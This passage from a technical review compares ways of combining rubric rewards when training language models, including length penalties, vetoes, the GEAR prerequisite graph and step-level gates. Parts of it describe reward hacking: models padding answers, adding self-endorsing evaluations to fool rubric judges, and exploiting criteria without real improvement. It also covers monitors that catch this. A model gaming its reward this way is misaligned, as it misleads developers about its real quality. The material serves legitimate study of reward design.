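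A length penalty during training reduced the figure for GPT-4o-mini from 43 to 0.2 percent, while the HealthBench score rose from 29.6 to 31.4 percent. But the limit favours short answers, so the penalty might not have raised the score if every answer had been allowed to finish. Length is also a problem for summed rewards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model trained on the sum wrote slightly more than the one trained on whole-list scores.

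There is less evidence that training exploits other aspects of style. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, who saw models add verbose evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric judges. A length penalty might not prevent this, since a model can endorse its own answer in a single sentence.

The choice of judge also matters. With a much higher length limit, the five models trained in *Judging the Judges* scored between 29.6 and 33.9 percent on HealthBench, compared with 25.7 percent for the untrained model. Using the best judge instead of the worst added about as many points as training with the worst judge did.

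Whole-list scoring also makes a bad reward harder to diagnose. With separate verdicts, developers can see which criteria the judge has started to credit and check whether the responses meet them. Mahmoud and colleagues did this every 25 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent over training. A single rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't show which criteria were credited, though developers could have a second judge score them separately for monitoring.

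Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. In their runs, this gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the frontier models' scores stopped improving, while the weak training judge's scores kept rising. The method does not need verdicts on separate criteria, so it might also work with whole-list rewards, but they tested it only on summed scores.

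## Training with veto and prerequisite rules

The grouped rewards in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* still let success in one group make up for failure in another. A veto instead cancels the whole reward, while a prerequisite rule withholds only the credit for one criterion unless the answer meets another. Several research groups have trained models with such rules, but few compared them with a plain sum.

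### Rubric Anchors

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B mainly on open-ended writing and conversation, using more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training samples. They treat the weighted sum as a baseline that misses how criteria affect one another, and they add four devices to it:

- A veto cancels the reward from all other criteria if an answer fails a critical one, such as a check for reward hacking.
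- Saturation makes further gains on a criterion worth less once its score is high, which encourages balanced improvement.
- Interaction terms let two criteria count for more or less together than they would separately.
- Reward shaping stretches the differences between high scores, which might otherwise be too close together to guide training.

Saturation flattens the top of the scale and shaping stretches it, so the two would work against each other on the same criterion.

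The veto has the clearest practical motive, because in early runs the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without really improving. Huang and colleagues examined answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and wrote a "defence rubric" against them for the later stages of training. They report that this prevented the reward spikes that had ruined earlier runs and let them train for longer. This is evidence for the defence rubric, but it compares earlier stages with later ones, and the training tasks also changed.

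In the main results, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 for the untrained model to 70.5 after training. The largest gain was 13 points on Judgemark, while the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 1.9 points. The average gain reflects the rubrics, the data and the training schedule as well as the veto, saturation and interaction terms, and this comparison doesn't measure the effects of those terms separately.

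### Which failures cancel the reward

Later methods differ in which criteria they gate and how much of the reward is at stake. *CARE* (2026) reserves the veto for criteria written to stop reward hacking. If $H$ is the set of those criteria, $s_k$ is 1 when the answer passes criterion $k$ and 0 when it fails, and $r$ is the ordinary rubric reward, the final reward is

$$r_{\text{veto}}=r\prod_{k\in H}s_k .$$

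One failure in $H$ sets the reward to zero, but among the remaining criteria a high score on one can still offset a low score on another. *CARE* cites Huang and colleagues as evidence that such vetoes work, although their main results don't isolate the veto's effect.

In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, a confirmed "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for both the rubric and a correct final answer. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, violating a strict criterion gives a penalty score only to that criterion's dimension, so other dimensions can offset the penalty.

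Yu and colleagues use a weighted sum as the reward but set it to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Averaged over 15 visual benchmarks, training with this reward scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training with a reward for correct final answers alone, depending on the training data. But the comparison introduces the rubric and the zeroing rule together, so it doesn't show whether a plain weighted sum would have done as well.

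They also took unusual care to get the verdicts right. Where possible, the judge only extracts a value from the answer, and a program checks it. Training the judge raised the share of answers on which it judged every criterion correctly from 51.9 to 87.3 percent. Each answer had about three criteria.

Even when the verdicts are accurate, this gate can give a good answer no reward, because it acts on scores that Yu and colleagues have already stretched within each group of answers. Suppose every answer passes two essential criteria, with scores from 0.91 to 0.99 on each. The best answer's scores become 1, and it gets the full reward. An answer with 0.97 on both, only 0.02 lower, gets 0.875 on both after stretching. That counts as partly meeting two essential criteria, so its reward is zero.

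### Credit without its prerequisite

Suppose a rubric gives credit for stating the evidence correctly and for using evidence to support the conclusion. An answer that misquotes a study and then argues well from the misquotation fails the first criterion but meets the second. A plain sum gives full credit for the second, although the argument rests on false evidence. Lv and colleagues call this false credit propagation. It can also affect penalties, when a rubric deducts points for breaking a rule that didn't apply.

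Their method, GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), links criteria in a graph. A link runs from a parent, such as correct evidence, to a child whose credit depends on it, such as good use of evidence. The judge scores every criterion from 0 to 1, and GEAR treats the score as the probability that the answer meets it. It then adjusts each child's score:

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

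Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for child $i$, $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of its parents, and $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of parent $j$. The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the child's score that remains if the parent fails completely. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for "activation" links, where the parent determines whether the child applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

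If the judge gives the use of evidence 0.9 and its correctness 0.1, and the link is a strong prerequisite, the adjusted score is

$$0.9\times(0.1+0.9\times0.2)=0.252.$$

A plain sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate would count 0. The table shows the same child with other parent scores, assuming the hard gate opens at 0.5.

| Parent's score | Plain sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
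| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If the judge wavers between 0.45 and 0.55, the child's credit changes by 0.9 under the hard gate and by about 0.07 under GEAR.

In GEAR, a failed parent criterion can only lower a child criterion's score. GEAR therefore cannot represent a criterion that changes from a merit to a fault, such as confidence when the answer is wrong, or one that requires only one of two prerequisites.

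### How the graph is made and how it fails

Before training, Qwen3-8B builds a graph for each rubric from the prompt and the criteria, without seeing any answers. It first labels each criterion as a core requirement, an extra, a penalty or a condition of applicability. Simple rules then determine which links are possible. For example, a core requirement can be the parent of any criterion except a condition of applicability, but an extra can't be the parent of a core requirement. For each possible link, the model chooses weak prerequisite, strong prerequisite, activation or no link, and the software removes links that would form a loop. HealthBench rubrics average 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links.

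In one example from the model's instructions, a patient has a potassium level of 3.9, and explaining that this level is normal is a strong prerequisite for concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause of the symptoms. In another, suggesting a muscle strain is a weak prerequisite for recommending warm compresses.

Two people checked 180 links and found 91.7 percent valid. Of the valid links, 87.3 percent had the right type, so about one link in five was invalid or had the wrong type. They did not check for missing links, which would let a response keep credit it should not get.

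Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with degraded graphs. When the links were rewired at random, the model's average benchmark score was 65.6, slightly below the 66.4 it reached with the plain sum, so discounting credit did not help when the links were meaningless. The score was 70.0 with the correct links but the same retention factor for all of them, and 72.6 with the full graph.

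A plausible link between criteria can still produce the wrong score. A third example in the instructions makes "Mentions the patient is pregnant" the activation parent of a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. If an answer never mentions the pregnancy, the parent scores close to 0 and the penalty almost disappears. An answer that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy would then lose fewer points than one that mentions it and still recommends the drug. The penalty should apply whenever the patient is pregnant, whether or not the answer mentions it.

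### Hard and graded gates compared

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each reward and tested them on HealthBench, WritingBench and PLawBench, a legal benchmark. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks and three training runs.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Prerequisites written into the criteria, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
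| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The differences are large compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was at most 0.7 points for the sum, the hard gate and GEAR. GEAR also beat the sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points under the benchmarks' own grading procedures. In 250 blind comparisons, people preferred the GEAR-trained model's answer to the sum-trained model's 72.9 percent of the time, excluding ties. But Lv and colleagues say this measures how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct.

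Writing the prerequisites into the criteria produced about half of GEAR's gain. Much of the problem with the plain sum may therefore come from criteria that omit their prerequisites.

The gains do not grow with the number of links. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GEAR added 6.2 points on HealthBench and 6.8 on PLawBench. PLawBench rubrics average 1.9 links, and 29 percent have none. On a rubric without links, GEAR gives the same score as the weighted sum. Such a large effect from so few links is surprising, although PLawBench has only 50 test questions and what a model learns on one prompt can affect its answers to others.

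Lv and colleagues think the hard gate did badly because it discards valid partial credit. When the judge gave both a parent criterion and its child at least 0.5, the hard gate kept 19 percent of the child's credit on average, and GEAR kept 27 percent. On 300 cases labelled by people, the hard gate kept 23 percent of the credit the answers deserved, and GEAR kept 65 percent.

These figures are strange for a hard gate. If the gate opened whenever a parent reached 0.5, a child with one satisfied parent would keep all its credit. Other unmet prerequisites may have closed the gate, or the judge's separate yes/no verdict may have been stricter than its score. Either way, the gate withheld most of the credit it was supposed to allow, so a hard gate that works as intended might not lose to the plain sum.

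Another test suggests that the hard gate's yes/no cutoff did more damage than strong suppression itself. Raising the retention factors to the fourth power cut the strong one from 0.2 to 0.0016 and the weak one from 0.6 to 0.13. A failed parent then removed nearly all of the child's credit in most cases, but the amount still depended smoothly on the parent's score. The average score fell from 72.6 to 68.0 but stayed above both the plain sum and the hard gate.

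### A gate on every reasoning step

Zhang and colleagues gated the reward for individual reasoning steps, using the rule that gives a step the lower of its logic and factual scores if either falls below 0.5. The reward for a whole answer was

$$R=3R_{\text{outcome}}+0.5R_{\text{format}}+\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}R_{\text{step},t},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on questions that combine facts from several documents (HotpotQA). The gated reward gave no measurable improvement over ordinary GRPO.

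One possible reason is that training used only two answers per prompt. GRPO's normalisation then gives them equal and opposite advantages however much their rewards differ, so a badly unsupported step has no more effect than a slightly weaker one. The outcome term may also limit the gate's effect. If it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer always gets the higher reward, and the step scores matter only when both answers are correct or both are wrong. At about 55 percent accuracy on GSM8K, that would still be roughly half of all pairs even if the answers were independent, so the gate had room to affect training.

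The experiments were also too small to rule out a useful effect. In a follow-up with four answers per prompt, 30 training steps and 100 test questions, the gated model got 19 questions right and the GRPO model 18. Removing the logic score from the gate and the sum gave 18, and removing the factual score gave 20. All of these results come from one random seed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula merging the separate scores into one number again before training uses them. They therefore moved the constraint to the final choice between finished answers. On HotpotQA, the default is the most common answer among the candidates. The judge's favourite can replace it only if the favourite appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the default does not. If neither appears, the system can use a newly derived answer that does.

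| Selection rule | GSM8K, correct | HotpotQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% |
| Judge's choice | 56.8% | 15.7% |
| Constrained rule | 58.2% | 17.3% |

The constrained rule did best on both sets, but its lead over the judge could be due to chance ($p=0.14$ and $p=0.06$). It also had an extra answer available that the other two rules lacked. On GSM8K, it returns a newly derived and checked solution if there is one, and otherwise the most common answer. Because it doesn't use the judge's preference there, the gain is evidence for checking calculations rather than for limiting the judge.

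In another test on 30 HotpotQA questions, the rule replaced the most common answer eight times and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Four of the replacements were the judge's choices and four were new answers. Choosing a final answer also avoids the problem that tied rewards cause in training, because it requires only a winner.

### Why hard rules lost in one study and won in another

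Lv and colleagues' hard gate did worse than a plain sum. All-or-nothing groups did better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Lv and colleagues | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge | Qwen3-8B | Doubao-mini |
| What the rule gates | Criteria with a prerequisite | Every criterion in a group |
| How the rule works | A formula combines separate verdicts | The judge gives one verdict per group |
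| Main measure | The benchmark's rubric score | Separate physician criteria |
| Hard rule against sum | 64.0 against 66.4 | 34.9 against 26.0 |

Judge noise is a plausible cause, since errors accumulate when an answer has to pass several separate checks. The fourth-power test supports this indirectly, because strong suppression did much less harm when scores were graded. Yu and colleagues' gate worked with a far more accurate judge, but they did not compare it with a sum. None of these studies kept a hard gate fixed and varied only the judge's accuracy, so this explanation is untested.

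There is better evidence that it matters where the rule operates. Lv and colleagues wrote the prerequisites into the criteria so that the judge could consider parent and child together. This method scored 69.9, against 64.0 for the hard gate with the same links and judge. The rewritten criteria also kept their graded scores, so the test does not isolate the effect of where the rule operates. But the groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were pass/fail and still beat the sum, which suggests that a hard rule can work if the judge applies it while reading the answer.

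ProRubric did about as well with all-or-nothing credit as with partial credit, which is a partial test of sparse rewards. Lv and colleagues' gate is unlikely to have produced many tied rewards, because criteria without prerequisites still earned credit. It more likely removed most of the incentive to meet the criteria that did have prerequisites. Gunjal and colleagues got a lower HealthBench score when they trained on essential criteria alone, which may be a similar effect.

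The choice of gated criteria matters for graded gates, since random links removed all of GEAR's advantage. Whether it matters for hard gates is untested. *CARE*'s veto on a few anti-hacking criteria is very different from a gate on most of a rubric, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

The evaluation may also have favoured the plain sum, because Lv and colleagues' benchmarks add up credit for separate criteria. A model trained with a hard gate loses points on them for skipping items that the gate had stopped rewarding. But summed benchmarks do not always favour a summed reward, since GEAR beat the sum on the same benchmarks, and the grouped reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* beat it on coverage, which is also a summed score. A direct test would be to grade Lv and colleagues' hard-gated and sum-trained models on criteria outside the rubric, or to have people compare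 the two models' answers. Lv and colleagues' human comparison covered only GEAR and the sum.
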